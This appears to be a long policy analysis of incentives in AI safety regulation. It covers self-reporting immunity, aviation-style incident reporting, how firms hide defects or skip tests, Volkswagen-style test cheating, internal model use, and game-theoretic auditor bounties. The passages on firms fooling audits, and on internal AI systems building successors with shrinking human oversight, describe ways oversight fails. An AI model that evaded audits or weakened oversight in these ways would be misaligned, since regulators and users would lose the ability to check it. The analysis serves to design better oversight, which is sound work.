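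To keep immunity from rewarding violations, the EPA makes a company that reports itself repay whatever it gained by breaking the rule. A factory that skipped required water samples, for example, still owes the cost of taking them. Under the same policy, the invented firm would owe the $30 million it gained by not waiting, so rushing and then confessing would bring no profit. The price of a water sample is easy to look up, but working out what a firm gained by launching six weeks early would mean estimating how many customers it would otherwise have lost to its rival.

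In 2005, about 1,500 facilities reported violations under the policy, while the EPA inspected or evaluated 21,000 and regulated about 1.1 million. Among reports from 2001 to 2005 with penalty data, 97% led to a complete waiver. Many of these violations may have been minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico, whose research Stafford discusses, found that most reports in the policy's first years concerned paperwork and record-keeping. They suggested that some companies might report small violations as "red herrings" to distract regulators from larger ones.

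In earlier research, Stafford found that reporting a violation makes future inspections less likely. She also found no significant evidence that the federal policy had changed compliance with hazardous waste rules overall, although similar state policies may have reduced violations. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of whether the policy has protected the environment.

Stafford added self-reporting to Harrington's two groups to find out how such a policy might backfire. Firms in her model can commit deliberate violations, such as failing to control pollution, or have accidental spills. They learn about a spill only if they pay for an internal audit, and they can report spills but not deliberate violations. In her main example, the fine for a spill falls from 10,000 to 100 if the firm reports it. Reporting a spill gives a targeted firm an 80% chance of regaining trusted status,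 compared with 20% for passing an inspection.

This leads some targeted firms to look for and clean up spills when they otherwise wouldn't. A few also stop their deliberate pollution, because a report helps them only if an inspector doesn't catch them in a deliberate violation. But other firms start polluting while trusted. They used to control their pollution for fear of demotion, but now they can easily regain trusted status. Stafford found that such changes usually occur only within narrow ranges of costs. Nobody knows how many real firms fall within those ranges, so the model doesn't show whether the policy helps overall.

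An AI firm could exploit similar rules by reporting a minor flaw to win back its status while it rushes out a model with a serious one. To prevent this, a regulator could restore trusted status only after an outside audit.

In Stafford's model, a trusted firm never reports a spill if reporting carries any fine, because it has no status to regain and nobody can discover the spill once the firm has cleaned it up. An AI firm might likewise repair a model quietly, and its rivals would then not learn about a flaw they may share. Keeping test records and old copies of the model would make silence riskier, because an auditor could still find the defect after the repair.

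### Aviation's reporting system

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects the person who reports. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, recalls clipping the corner of restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out, and he thought he had permission to enter. He reported his mistake to NASA, which runs the system but has no power to punish pilots. NASA protected his identity, and because he filed promptly, he received limited immunity for an inadvertent violation.

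The FAA, which can punish pilots, left NASA to run the system. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, explain that NASA removes identifying details from reports and that, with some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports in enforcement. Individual reports stay confidential, but pilots anywhere can read the database and a regular bulletin of lessons.

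ASRS has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that other sources had missed and helping the industry learn from them. The reports alone can't show how many accidents the system prevented. People choose whether to file, so a rise in reports could mean more mistakes or more trust in NASA. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also changed over the same decades, so even a fall in accidents couldn't be credited to ASRS alone.

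The system has also been hard to copy. American railways have a similar programme, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

ASRS offers immunity to people whom the FAA could otherwise punish. AI engineers need no licence from a regulator, so immunity would be worth little to them. They have more to fear from their employers, so confidentiality and protection from retaliation would help them more. Immunity would be valuable to an AI company, but the company also profits from a rushed release, whereas a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace usually gains nothing.

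### No-fault reporting for AI

Several recent proposals would bring aviation-style reporting to AI, but they differ in whom they would protect. Barkett and colleagues want an anonymous, no-fault system modelled on ASRS. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the governor's working group, calls for incident reporting and recommends legal safe harbours for outside evaluators. These would protect people who test a company's model, but not the company that released it.

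The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, in which organisations would share information mainly about AI security incidents. Accascina supports the idea but points out that it has no equivalent of NASA. The participating organisations would run the exchange, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". He wants reports to stay confidential and their lessons to become public by default, and he would not let the company involved decide alone whether publication is safe.

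Justin Philip Flores, commenting on the article, doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get. He adds that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place without a report, while outsiders often can't see what happens inside an AI company. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of detection is lower, so a company has less reason to come forward and would demand a larger reduction in the penalty. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

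Wei and Heim are also unsure that aviation is the right model. Competition discourages AI developers from sharing information, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes. A relationship as close as the one between the FAA and airlines could give AI companies too much influence over their regulator. They also warn that one system can rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because people stop volunteering information when it may lead to a fine. They suggest that governments may need separate systems.

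Companies could then be required to report serious incidents, with protection reserved for near misses and for defects they find before those defects cause harm. According to Wei and Heim, China, the EU, California and South Korea had all adopted some form of compulsory reporting for general-purpose AI by November 2025. A protected channel could still add a great deal, because most safety incidents cause no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody.

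Under either system, a company can report only what it has recorded. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices that an attacker has been slowly corrupting an AI agent.

The wording of a reporting duty also affects what companies disclose. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American data breach reporting laws. Requiring companies to notify state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%.

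## How firms hide defects or avoid finding them

Audits, bounties and trusted status all depend on somebody learning about a defect, so a firm can get around them by hiding defects or by not looking for them. Managers at the invented firm could conceal the 12 failures from the auditor. They could also have chosen strategic ignorance by cancelling the 500 attempts, leaving them with no known failures to conceal.

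The managers could also use the unrepaired model where the rule doesn't apply. For example, if the law covers only models on public sale, they could use it in the firm's own research department, which would still be rushed deployment.

An employee can tell a regulator about hidden results, but not about the results of a test that nobody ran. Requiring the test would help with strategic ignorance, where a firm avoids testing so that it won't find defects, but the firm could still hide the results. Whether a firm avoids the test or hides the results depends mostly on what each would cost.

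### When a larger fine buys better hiding

A regulator can save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily while keeping the expected sanction the same, but higher fines also give offenders more reason to spend money on avoiding detection. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that once the cost of this avoidance is counted, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

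In the running example, suppose again that the six-week repair costs the firm $30 million, and that audits and employee reports together give a 58% chance of detection. Now suppose the firm can spend $15 million on concealment, which cuts the audit's chance of finding the defect from 40% to 10% and the employees' chance of reporting it from 30% to 5%. The chance of detection becomes

1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%.

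The table shows what each choice would cost the firm on average, in millions of dollars.

| Sanction | Release without hiding | Hide and release | Repair first | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 30 | Release without hiding |
| 60 | 34.8 | 23.7 | 30 | Hide and release |
| 100 | 58 | 29.5 | 30 | Hide and release |
| 110 | 63.8 | 31 | 30 | Repair first |

If the firm couldn't hide anything, a sanction of about $52 million would be enough to make it repair the model, but because it can, the sanction has to exceed about $103 million.

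Raising the sanction from $30 million to $100 million would reduce the chance of anyone finding the defect from 58% to 14.5%, and the defective model would go on sale either way.

Low fines may also explain why a firm appears honest. Leaving aside lawsuits and its reputation, the invented firm would have no financial reason to hide anything under SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. If California raised the maximum to $60 million, the firm would start hiding defects.

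### What would make hiding too expensive

At a sanction of $100 million, hiding the defect is only $500,000 cheaper than repairing it, and either of two changes would make repair the cheaper choice. The first is to make employees harder to silence. If they still have a 20% chance of reporting, the chance of detection is 28% and hiding costs the firm $43 million. The second is to punish concealed defects more heavily than defects the firm didn't hide. With a sanction of $150 million for concealed defects, hiding costs $36.75 million.

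The answer changes if the rival brings its launch forward and the delay costs $50 million.

| Conditions | Cost of hiding and releasing | If delay costs $30M | If delay costs $50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment works as described above | $29.5M | Hides | Hides |
| Employees still have a 20% chance of reporting | $43M | Repairs | Hides |
| Concealed defects carry a $150M sanction | $36.75M | Repairs | Hides |
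| Both changes | $57M | Repairs | Repairs |

In the closer race, the two changes are enough only when combined, so a legislature that expects competition to intensify would have reason to adopt both.

But the heavier sanction has the same weakness as a discount for accidental defects. The regulator has to show what the firm knew, so the firm has more reason not to run the test.

### More audits and less care

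The hypothetical firm already has a defect and must choose whether to repair it. More audits or a larger sanction may make it more likely to repair the defect, but can't make it less likely. A firm still deciding how careful to be can respond differently.

*Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* models a company that audits its supplier to prevent disasters such as factory fires and toxic leaks. The supplier can put effort into preventing harm or into hiding information to pass the audit. Under what the paper calls a "backfiring condition", more auditing leads the supplier to hide more and take less care. This condition holds if the supplier's hiding is likely to succeed.

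In a hypothetical example, a supplier faces one audit a year, which has a 40% chance of exposing a hazard. The buyer adds a second audit, and the supplier responds by hiding the hazard better, which cuts each audit's chance of exposing it to 15%. The chance of exposure over the year falls from 40% to about 28%, so the supplier gains less by removing the hazard than before.

Under the same condition, penalizing suppliers for trying to deceive the auditor can also backfire, so the $150 million sanction might not work on a firm that is still deciding how much care to take. A supplier that is paid less takes more care, perhaps because it has less to lose by failing an audit. By that logic, making trusted status very valuable could be a mistake wherever AI firms can easily deceive their auditors. The paper has only anecdotal evidence that the condition is common, so it gives regulators a reason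 to check how often audits miss hidden defects, but not to audit less.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Requiring a firm to disclose the risks it finds can discourage it from testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that a seller may fail to test its product and disclose the results if disclosure is compulsory, but not if it is voluntary.

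The reason is that buyers interpret silence differently when disclosure is mandatory. Suppose testing is free and disclosure is voluntary. Buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide, so any seller whose result is better than buyers suspect will publish it. That makes the remaining silent sellers look worse, and eventually nearly all of them test and disclose. But if the law requires sellers to disclose whatever they know, buyers take silence to mean that the seller hasn't tested. They then have no reason to assume the worst, so a seller can safely avoid testing.

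Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied what happens when testing costs money and some firms can do it more cheaply than others. Let *h* be the harm that a product is expected to cause and *π*(*h*) the firm's profit when buyers know *h*. If disclosure is compulsory, a test is worth

*E*[*π*(*h*)] − *π*(*E*[*h*])

to the firm, where *E* means the average over all the results it might get. This is the average profit when buyers know the result, minus the profit when they assume average harm. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one, so a test is worth more.

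Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A firm earns $25 million if buyers know its product is safe, $9 million if they know it is dangerous, and $16 million if they assume average risk. Testing costs $3 million for half of the firms and $10 million for the rest.

If disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests can expect to earn $17 million before paying for the test, only $1 million more than a firm that doesn't. No firm therefore runs the test, and the duty to disclose produces no information.

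If disclosure is voluntary, firms with cheap tests run them, and those that get bad results keep quiet. Buyers can't tell these firms from the ones that never tested, so they treat every silent firm as somewhat riskier than average. A silent firm therefore earns about $13.4 million. Testing gives a firm an even chance of earning $25 million instead, so the test is worth about $5.8 million, enough to pay for a $3 million test but not a $10 million one.

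Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything firms know, including bad news, but firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary. In their model, the benefit of the extra testing is that more good news reaches buyers. The model leaves out that AI firms can also fix the defects they find, so discouraging testing could do more harm than it does in the model.

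Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was, and the two rules have the same effect. Customers expect compensation if something goes wrong, so they don't need to know the risk, and the firm gains nothing by hiding it. Strict liability is a less reliable solution for AI because the victims of a cyberattack may have no contract with the developer and no way of showing which model the attacker used.

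### How the regime could increase unsafe releases

The same problem can arise when the firm reports to a regulator instead of its customers. A second invented firm hasn't yet tested its model, which has a 50% chance of containing a serious defect. Testing costs $10 million and always finds the defect if there is one, and repairing it costs $30 million. Releasing the model with the defect would cost the firm $60 million in expected sanctions, lawsuits and lost business.

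| Rules | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting costs | 10 + ½ × 30 = $25M | ½ × 60 = $30M | Tests |
| Each finding brings $20M in reporting costs | 10 + ½ × (30 + 20) = $35M | $30M | Releases untested |
| Same, with an expected penalty of $10M for not testing | $35M | 30 + 10 = $40M | Tests |

The $20 million might include extra audits, lawyers' fees, lost trusted status and time spent waiting for the regulator's response. If 100 such firms had no reporting costs, every firm would test its model and repair any defects, so none would release a defective one. With the reporting costs, no firm would test, about 50 would release defective models, and the regulator would receive no defect reports.

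This firm won't test if its reporting costs are more than $10 million, so a regulator only has to bring them below that level, which protected self-reporting could do. The regulator could instead penalize the firm for not testing, which works if the firm expects the penalty to exceed $5 million. An auditor can usually tell more easily whether a firm ran a required test than whether its model has a rare flaw. If the auditor had an 80% chance of noticing a missing test, a fine of $12.5 million would produce an expected penalty of $10 million.

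Firms' liability for defects they didn't know about matters as much. Suppose a court is more lenient with such firms, so that releasing an undiscovered defect costs $40 million instead of $60 million. Not testing then costs $20 million on average, less than the $25 million cost of testing, so the firm won't test even if reporting is free.

The firm might also test and repair the model but break its duty to report the defect. It would pay the same $25 million as before, plus the expected penalty for not reporting. If that penalty were more than $10 million per finding, the firm would do better to skip the test. A regulator should therefore punish a firm much more severely for hiding a defect in a released model than for repairing one without reporting it.

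### Who decides which tests to require

A penalty for not testing works only if the regulator knows which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should simply make firms disclose the results. In practice, its rules have gaps. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. An AI rule could similarly require firms to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but not test for an ability that nobody had thought of when the legislature passed the rule.

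Courts can fill some of these gaps. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court held that the omission was negligent because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo at risk. An AI company that skipped a cheap test for a serious danger might lose on the same grounds, even if its competitors skipped it too. But courts rule after the damage is done, so the company would have to guess in advance which omissions they would find negligent.

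Rivals could run some of the tests that a firm skips. In *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, Plambeck and Taylor (2015) note that firms have a reason to look for violations in each other's products, because the regulator may then block a competitor's sales. In their model, firms do less of this testing when the regulator also tests, and compliance can even fall. They find that relying on competitors works well in industries with a moderate number of firms, each with a strong brand and high quality. The leading AI companies roughly fit that description, but each can usually test a rival's model only once it is on sale, so their testing would do little to prevent its initial release.

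### Volkswagen and predictable tests

In the best-known case of a firm cheating a regulator's test, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised when official emissions testing was under way. The pollution controls worked as the rules required during testing but did less on the road, where the cars emitted far more. The scandal became public in 2015, after independent researchers had measured emissions during ordinary driving.

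The official tests produced real measurements, but they didn't show how the cars behaved in use. The same could happen with an AI model, because a company that runs it on its own servers controls which version each user receives. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the model it examined is the one customers get. Independent tests through ordinary customer accounts would check this, as the road measurements did for the cars.

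*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) gives Volkswagen as an example of how gaming becomes easier when polluters can anticipate the regulator's measurements. The study itself examines a less dramatic case, the EPA's monitoring of fine particles in the air. The EPA uses a network of ground monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits. To save money, it lets many of the monitors take readings only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year in advance.

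The ground monitors can't show what happens on the other five days, so Zou used satellite readings. He compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Several checks support the conclusion that people were responding to the calendar:

- Zou found no gap around sites that took readings every day.
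- He also found none around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit.
- When a one-day-in-six monitor closed, the gap around it disappeared, because pollution rose on the days when it would have been running.

The 1.6% gap varied widely with a county's recent pollution. It exceeded 7% when pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and almost disappeared when the air had recently been clean. If AI firms behaved the same way, gaming would be concentrated among firms that were close to failing, and a study of average behaviour could miss most of it.

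Local governments may have contributed to this, since the EPA penalizes them as well as factories. Zou found that officials were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy on monitored days, which accounts for about 100 of 6,232 warnings. He couldn't observe who else was cutting pollution, but the pollution gap tended to be large in areas with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can adjust their output.

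More frequent monitoring seemed to help. Around sites that took readings one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou warns that firms and officials could still game this schedule. This result is more encouraging than that of the model in which extra audits led suppliers to hide more. But the EPA didn't assign the schedules at random and often chose more frequent readings for more polluted areas. The safer lesson for AI is that if a company knows the date of its yearly audit, the auditor may learn only how it behaves that month, which is a reason for the unannounced inspections that Brundage and colleagues want.

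### Records that nobody makes

Local governments also operate many of the monitors themselves, so they could skip readings, which is simpler than reducing pollution. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined whether they do this when they expect bad air. Officials issue public alerts based on their forecasts, so the researchers checked whether monitors tended to shut down at the same times as these alerts. They started with one monitor in Jersey City, then tested more than 1,300 across the country and found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

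That is a small share of American metropolitan areas, so skipping readings doesn't appear to be the norm. The method could be useful for AI because it looks for a pattern in missing data. An auditor could check whether a firm's tests tend to stop soon after an engineer warns of a problem. The auditor would need access to internal messages as well as test logs, and a firm that expected the check might also discourage engineers from putting warnings in writing.

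Cybersecurity offers evidence that fear of liability can stop companies from writing down what they find. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and people who investigate breaches. American law often keeps a company's communications with its lawyers out of court, so companies put lawyers in charge of breach investigations. The lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and limit which employees can see the findings. Increasingly, they ask investigators not to write a final report.

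This secrecy also harms the attacked company, because its own staff may never learn how to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these practices make it substantially harder for companies to learn from incidents and for regulators to investigate them. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) also reports that lawyers restrict access to the documents an investigation produces. The study drew on 69 interviews, data on commercial relationships and a workshop to check the results, according to Schneier on Security's *How Attorneys Are Harming Cybersecurity Incident Response* (2023). The two studies share three researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

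Interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and that lawyers adopt them to protect their clients. The interviews don't show how many investigations end without a report, or how many would have produced one if the company had faced less liability. They also cover what companies do after an attack, when a lawsuit may already be likely. An AI firm deciding whether to test an unreleased model is in a different position, because it can still fix any defect before anyone gets hurt.

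Companies can also have good reasons to keep records. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the nuclear industry by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that thorough documentation of how a company manages its risks can significantly reduce its liability and improve its access to insurance. This is consistent with the cybersecurity studies, because a record that a company found a danger helps its defence if the company fixed the danger, but helps the other side if the company ignored it. Before an investigation starts, the company's lawyers don't know which kind of record it will produce.

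Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigation documents confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring attacked companies to disclose specific technical evidence. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim over an AI incident, so a company that didn't ask for a report could lose its payout. They also want governments to clarify who is liable and make voluntary reporting easier. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and several of his co-authors work for other insurers, so they have a commercial interest in this solution. The insurance proposal would apply only after an incident and only to insured companies.

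Less is known about whether AI companies avoid testing their models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that competition might lead developers to release models despite finding risks, or to cut corners on testing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) says racing might leave tests for dangerous abilities undeveloped. Both papers argue from incentives and don't count the tests that companies decided to skip.

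*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nine dealt with safety evaluations, and only one built simple demonstrations of deception or similar behaviour in AI systems. These counts are weak evidence that companies prefer not to look for bad news. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies leave some research unpublished, sometimes for good reasons such as keeping attackers from learning about defences. The companies may also have thought other research more urgent.

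### Use inside the company

A firm can follow every rule on public releases and still use a dangerous model internally. Kierans and colleagues relay a warning by Stix and others that AI companies may keep their most advanced systems for internal use for long periods, to speed up their own research. Regulators might not know about these systems, which could have wider permissions than a public product and help build their successors with less and less human oversight.

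Kierans and colleagues compare this with Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Researchers who studied the industry's governance found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which let serious safety problems persist despite formal compliance. The comparison is a warning about what could happen, and doesn't show that AI companies have moved risky work in-house to avoid regulation. They would have commercial reasons to use their best models internally even without regulation.

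Some evidence from government purchasing suggests that activity shifts in response to uneven scrutiny. *Can Audits Backfire* examines purchasing in Chile, where auditors scrutinised auctions much more closely than contracts that officials awarded directly. The results are consistent with the audits distorting how officials bought goods and services. An AI regulator that examined only public products could create a similar distortion.

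Internal use can also make a public release safer while increasing the risk inside the company. Suppose the invented firm uses its unrepaired model for research during the six weeks of repairs and gains $10 million. Waiting then costs it $20 million instead of $30 million. Since hiding the defect and releasing the model would cost $29.5 million, the firm repairs the public version before releasing it. A regulator that counted only public releases would record an improvement, even though the firm's researchers had used the defective model for six weeks.

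Kierans and colleagues recommend auditing and monitoring from the earliest stages of development. A rule covering internal use would also have to define that term, since engineers must run an unfinished model to test it. The rule could count a model as in use once the firm has connected it to systems it could damage or given it work that the firm relies on. Outside researchers and rivals can't examine a model that never leaves the company, so enforcement would depend heavily on auditors with access to internal systems and on employees who felt able to report what they saw.

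## What simulations with rule-following firms show

The calculations so far have covered one or two firms that know every cost and choose the cheapest option. Real managers often have to guess the chance of detection, and may copy a competitor that seems to be doing well, as firms did in the race model. That model is an example of evolutionary simulation, a method biologists first used to analyse contests between animals.

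### How an evolutionary simulation works

The researcher gives each simulated firm a strategy, such as always following safety procedures, and a formula for what it earns against firms with the same or a different strategy. The program picks a firm at random and compares its average payoff, *f*₁, with another firm's, *f*₂. The firm copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*f*₂ − *f*₁))).

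The number *β* sets how strongly firms respond to a difference in payoffs. If *β* is 0.02, a firm has a 73% chance of copying another firm that earns 50 more and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 50 less, so firms sometimes copy a bad strategy.

Firms also occasionally try a strategy at random, so that strategies that have died out can return. Researchers usually assume that this happens so rarely that each new strategy either takes over the industry or disappears before the next one arrives. Over many repetitions, this gives the share of time the industry spends under each strategy. A result of "30% unsafe" therefore means that all firms are unsafe together 30% of the time, not that 30% of firms are unsafe at any moment. Researchers can calculate these shares directly in simple models, but in complicated ones they run the program repeatedly with different random numbers and average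 the results.

### Sanctions and rewards between rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds sanctions and rewards to the race model. The new version has no regulator, so the firms sanction and reward each other. A careful firm can slow a rival that was careless in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can instead speed up a careful rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either choice also slows the firm that makes it.

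As before, carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, so firms without incentives become careful only when the risk of disaster is above 78%, although they would be jointly better off being careful above 33%. Now suppose that a careful firm can completely halt a careless rival, but only by halting its own work too, so that neither wins the prize. In the model, this makes firms careful whenever the risk is above 33%, because careless firms can no longer do well by beating careful ones to the prize. When two sanctioning firms meet, neither has anything to punish, so they share the prize as usual.

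The improvement is temporary. While every firm is careful, firms willing to punish earn exactly as much as the others, so the willingness to punish can fade by chance. Careless firms then return, and the cycle repeats.

A sanction that slows the rival a lot and costs the punisher little can also do too much. Below a 33% risk, it can make firms careful even though they would jointly earn more by being careless, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards didn't have this effect in their simulations, but were usually less effective at reducing carelessness in the dilemma zone. If a reward adds *a* to the speed of a careful rival and costs the giver *b*, firms that give rewards have the advantage over careless ones when the risk of disaster is above

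1 − (1 + *a* − *b*) / (3*s*),

where *s* is the speed of a careless firm and a careful firm's normal speed is 1. With *s* = 1.5, a reward that adds 3 and costs 1.5 lowers the threshold from 78% to about 44%. But that reward would make a careful firm four times as fast, which no amount of shared staff is likely to achieve. Firms that give rewards also remain rare, because a careful firm earns more by accepting rewards and giving none.

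Trusted status could resemble these rewards if it shortened the path to release for careful firms, which could then release early without rushing. The simulated rewards are harder to abuse, though, because every firm sees whether its rival was careful in the last round, while a regulator sees only a record that a firm can keep clean by hiding defects.

Han and colleagues recommend strong sanctions for technologies already known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products, and rewards where the risk is unclear. This advice, like the "innovation zone", does not count harm to outsiders. Counting that harm makes uncertainty about the risk a weaker argument against sanctions.

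### Commitments with a penalty attached

A later model makes sanctions apply only to firms that have accepted them. Two firms may agree to be careful, and either can then face a penalty for breaking the agreement. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares the results with those of the other race models:

| Rule | Dilemma zone, where firms would jointly gain from care | Low-risk projects |
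|---|---|---|
| No incentives | Firms are careless | Firms work fast |
| Sanctions for every careless firm | Less carelessness | Some firms slow down unnecessarily |
| Sanctions only for breaking a commitment | Much less carelessness | Firms work fast |

Firms with low-risk projects can avoid the sanctions by not signing anything. This is an advantage over a general penalty when the regulator can't tell which projects are dangerous.

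However, firms will sign only agreements that suit them, and an agreement between two developers may not protect anyone else. Someone also has to notice when a firm breaks its promise. The commitment that Anthropic dropped in 2026 isn't a good test of the model, because Anthropic made it alone, while the simulated firms bind each other.

### Why auditor bounties undermine themselves

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, added outside auditors to the race model. Their simulation has 50 auditors and 50 AI firms. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A capable auditor catches a careless firm 60% of the time but earns 1 unit less than an incapable auditor, which never catches anyone. The government can't tell the two kinds apart.

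The firms can respond to their auditor's capability because they see it before they decide how careful to be. A firm may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a capable auditor.

In the main example, the prize is worth 100 per round, carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Two careful firms earn 49 each, after paying 1 for safety. With an incapable auditor, a careful firm loses the race to a careless rival and still pays for safety, so its payoff is −1. A capable auditor has a 60% chance of catching the rival, which must then work at half the careful firm's speed. The careful firm wins two-thirds of those races, so its expected payoff rises to 39. The careless firm loses much less than the careful one gains, so audits in this model work largely by raising the careful firm's payoff against a careless rival.

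The government can encourage capable auditors by offering an auditor bounty, paid only for catching an unsafe firm, or by paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that miss one. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme a "vigilant incentive". The table applies their formulas to a payment of 1.2.

| What the firms do | Bounty, capable auditor | Bounty, incapable auditor | Vigilant payment, capable auditor | Vigilant payment, incapable auditor |
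|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a capable auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, an auditor does better by not investing in its capability, whatever the firms do. In the long run, no auditor invests, and firms are as careless as they would be without audits.

A bounty of 1.2 is too small to work even if every firm is unsafe, because a 60% chance of earning it doesn't cover the cost of becoming capable. A bounty above about 1.67 would cover it, but once an auditor became capable, its firms would act safely, so it would catch nobody and lose 1. It would then stop investing, and the firms would become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues conclude that spending more on bounties wouldn't help.

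That conclusion depends on firms knowing how capable their auditor is. If they had to choose without knowing, and the bounty was 10, an auditor would gain from becoming capable whenever more than about 17% of firms were unsafe, since 17% × 60% × 10 is about 1. Bounties might keep the share of unsafe firms down to roughly that level, but they couldn't reduce it to zero. AI firms that choose their own auditors will usually have a good idea of how capable those auditors are, so bounties would make more sense for auditors that the state assigned or sent without warning.

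The journal version, Bova et al. (2024), tested a mixture of the two payments. The system still worked when bounties made up 10% of the money, but collapsed at 20%. The collapse is less dramatic than it looks, because taking 20% from a payment of 1.2 leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, just below the 1 unit that becoming capable costs. Taking 10% leaves 1.08. A government with a slightly larger budget could presumably afford a larger share of bounties.

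Bova and colleagues add that an auditor paid only for catching firms that break the rules has a reason to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when most firms follow them. A public rating that favoured auditors with many catches could have the same effect as a bounty if a good rating brought them more work.

### Why the result doesn't apply to whistleblowers

These bounties go to auditors, so the result does not show that rewards for whistleblowers fail. An auditor has to pay for its ability to detect violations before it knows whether there will be any, whereas the invented firm's engineers learn about the 12 failures by doing their ordinary jobs. If a reporting bounty leads the firm to comply, its employees earn no reward, but they remain just as able to notice the next defect.

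Outside researchers are closer to auditors, because they may spend months learning how to attack a model and will look for other work if they stop finding anything. Bova and colleagues exclude today's bug bounties from their warning because companies offer them voluntarily and aren't usually punished for what the researchers find. They think the warning would apply if a regulator penalised companies directly based on bug bounty results. A reporting bounty that sent outsiders' findings to the regulator might therefore need to pay some researchers even when they find nothing.

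### Paying auditors unless they miss a violation

With the vigilant payment, a capable auditor earns 0.2 from firms that behave only when it is watching, and an incapable one earns nothing. Auditors now have a reason to invest, and firms then have a reason to be careful. The payment has to be greater than

*k* / (1 − *q*²),

where *k* is the extra cost of being capable and *q* is the incapable auditor's chance of catching an unsafe firm. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If incapable auditors catch half of unsafe firms, the payment must exceed 1.33.

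The payment doesn't eliminate carelessness. If firms are always safe, an incapable auditor earns 1.2 and a capable one 0.2, so auditors gradually stop investing in capability and some firms become careless again. If firms are always unsafe, even capable auditors lose money, because they miss too many violations to keep the payment. An industry that starts out unsafe can therefore take a long time to become safe.

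The harder problem is that the government has to find out what the auditors missed, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only 20% of the violations that incapable auditors overlook, those auditors would keep the money 80% of the time, and the payment would have to be above 5 to make capability worthwhile. Gujarat's regulator could detect inaccurate audits by sending engineers to repeat the readings. For AI, the evidence might come from repeated tests, incidents or employees, so a reporting bounty could help keep both auditors and firms honest.

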